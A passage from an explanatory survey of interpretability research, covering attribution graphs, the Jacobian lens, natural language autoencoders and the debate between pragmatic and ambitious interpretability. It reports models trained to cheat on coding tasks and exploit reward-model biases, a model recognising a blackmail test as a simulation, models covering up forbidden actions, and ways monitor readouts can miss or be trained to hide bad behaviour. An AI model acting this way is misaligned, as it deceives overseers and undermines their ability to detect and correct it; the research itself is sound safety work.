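Because the graphs copy the attention patterns from the real model, they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Researchers had already used induction heads to explain this behaviour in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

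In another example, the model must choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph shows that the model answers B because a feature marks the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team found by hand three features that seem to respond to correct options, and interventions showed that these features matter.

Ameisen and colleagues outline a way to extend the graphs to attention. The attention score between two tokens is the product of a query and a key, so researchers can divide it among pairs of features, one from each token. This would show, for instance, that the word "Aunt" at both places raised the attention to "Sally". One problem is the number of pairs, because 235 active features at each token give up to about 55,000 pairs per head for every two tokens. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying them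 one at a time could mislead researchers. The team suggests training an interpretable replacement for the attention layers, like the transcoder that replaces the MLPs.

### The Jacobian lens

Other tools only read out what the model's activity represents, without tracing the circuit. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the lens takes each word in Claude's vocabulary and finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later.

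The researchers first take a layer and calculate how a small change to its residual stream would affect the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts, which gives a matrix J for that layer. To read the activity h on a new prompt, they calculate

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into logits, norm rescales the activity to a standard size, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the readout. The averaging matters because an effect measured on a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the needs of that prompt.

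Once a team has the matrices, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer and works on any prompt. The readout is a ranked list of words. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the lens doesn't show which parts of the model produced "spider" or which parts use it.

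To find out whether the model uses what the lens displays, the team exchanged the strengths of two words' patterns and left the rest of the activity alone. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They ran larger sets of such swaps on several kinds of task:

| Task | Trials | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a two-step question after a swap of the unstated middle step | 50 questions | 54% in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5 |
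| Answer one of 16 kinds of question after a swap of its subject, such as France for China | 192 swaps | 40%, or 53% with a swap of double strength |
| Name a passage's language, or answer a question that depends on it | 8 passages | Nearly all |
| Continue the passage, or notice a sentence in another language | 8 passages | Almost none |

The last row shows a limit of the lens. When the team replaced Spanish with French, the model named French authors but kept writing fluent Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the readout on all four tasks, so its presence doesn't mean the model is using it for the task.

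The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens's readout. It can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did this, and swapping number words didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length directly, numbers appeared and swaps changed the answer. Activity that the lens can read never made up more than 10% of the total variation, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks rely on it. A clean readout is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong with a model being monitored.

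The lens also cannot identify concepts that take more than one token, doesn't show how the listed words relate to one another, and produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers can't interpret some of the readouts from later layers either. Neel Nanda replicated some of the basic findings on a non-Anthropic, open-weight model for a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and the Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model.

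### Tests on models trained to misbehave

The researchers also tested whether the lens could reveal misbehaviour in models that earlier teams had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was given an ordinary request to write a credit-card number checker, the lens readout at the first word of its answer included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across 40 coding prompts, such words were common in this model's readouts and nearly absent from a normal model's.

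The same words were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had read documents about cheating but hadn't yet gone through the training that taught it to cheat. The lens therefore can't reliably distinguish a model that cheats from one that has only learned about cheating. Forty prompts are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate in everyday use well. Even if 40 randomly chosen prompts produced no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 7%, far too high for a system that handles millions of conversations.

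A second model had a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that scored its answers during training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in those of a normal model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older tool that applies the model's output step directly to its middle layers.

Lindsey and colleagues had used attribution graphs to study a model from the same earlier work. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats, but in only one when they removed the chat format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. But when the model showed another of the biases by recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, features unrelated to the hidden goal contributed most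 to the recommendation. Training had apparently also made the model recommend chocolate out of habit, so a monitor that checked only for the goal could miss this behavior.

In both cases, the researchers knew what the misbehaviour was before they looked. They counted words from a prepared list or searched for features about a known subject. An auditor of a new model would have to notice a suspicious word without knowing which one to expect.

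### Translating activity into text

Some tools describe a model's internal activity in whole sentences. In May 2026 Anthropic presented one in *Natural Language Autoencoders* and released versions for four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. One language model turns a vector of activations into a description, another tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original. In a scenario that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions suggested that Claude had recognised the situation as a simulation.

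A close match shows that the description contains enough information to rebuild the vector, but doesn't show that every statement in it is true. The two models could come to rely on phrases that identify a vector without describing it accurately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that such methods can express relationships and longer concepts that the Jacobian lens can't, but that they require much more computation and may produce details that the activity doesn't support. Researchers can limit this risk by treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it with an intervention, as they do with attribution graphs.

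### Changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe the team's new approach, which starts from a practical safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task, a testable stand-in for the real goal. The team was familiar with the older programme, since its members include Conmy, whose ACDC algorithm automated the search for circuits.

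*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that simple methods can work better than complex ones. Its motivating example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which makes the test misleading. Anthropic's researchers reduced this recognition by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the model's activity. This is one example, and Nanda's team picked it to illustrate its argument, but other attempts to use interpretability in practice had disappointed. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that by 2024 and 2025 different teams were finding different features in the same model, and that lie detectors built on such features generally did no better than simpler ones.

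Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found a complete account difficult to produce, but translating network activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic now uses tools that do this in the monitors it runs on its models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

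Much of Lindsey's argument is that short-term work is needed, rather than that the old programme has failed. Developers can often spot a problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to find out what led to particular incidents. These are good reasons to put short-term work first. They would apply even if full reverse engineering were going well, so the change of priorities is only limited evidence that it can't succeed.

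### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, set out the opposing view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The post is a personal opinion, not OpenAI's position. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao argues that understanding should help most when a model's behaviour fits two explanations, such as that it is well-behaved or that it is scheming. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail on future models.

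As evidence of progress, Gao compares OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits with the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads with 64 channels each. The weight-sparse circuits use around half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that Gao considers about as complex, and they pass a slightly stricter ablation test. But the two results come from different tasks, and OpenAI trained its models to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, and expects that researchers can extend the method to existing models.

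According to the post, every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. Gao presents this as room for improvement, since researchers can use weaker tests for now and gradually tighten them. But progress on a weak test may reflect gaps in the test, as in the replication where pruning found a small circuit for a nonsensical task. Gao's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Cammarata is also optimistic, but because of the audits of ordinary neurons.

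One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is probably impossible because models absorb so much of the world's detail. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. The critic had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but finds that backup and negative heads, like those in IOI, make even those arguments difficult in practice. The critic still wants ambitious work to continue as part of a mixed portfolio, partly because it may carry over better to future systems, and so disagrees with Gao mainly about what it can achieve.

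A supporter of Gao's view raised a problem for the practical approach. Developers who use a readout to decide which models to keep or how to train them may favour models whose bad behaviour doesn't show up in the readout. Anthropic's work shows that training can change what the Jacobian lens displays. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more common in its readouts on uninterrupted tasks, and its average dishonesty score on a test about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the patterns for those words, the score rose back to 0.22. The readout and the behaviour improved together in that experiment, but a monitor would fail if training improved only the readout.
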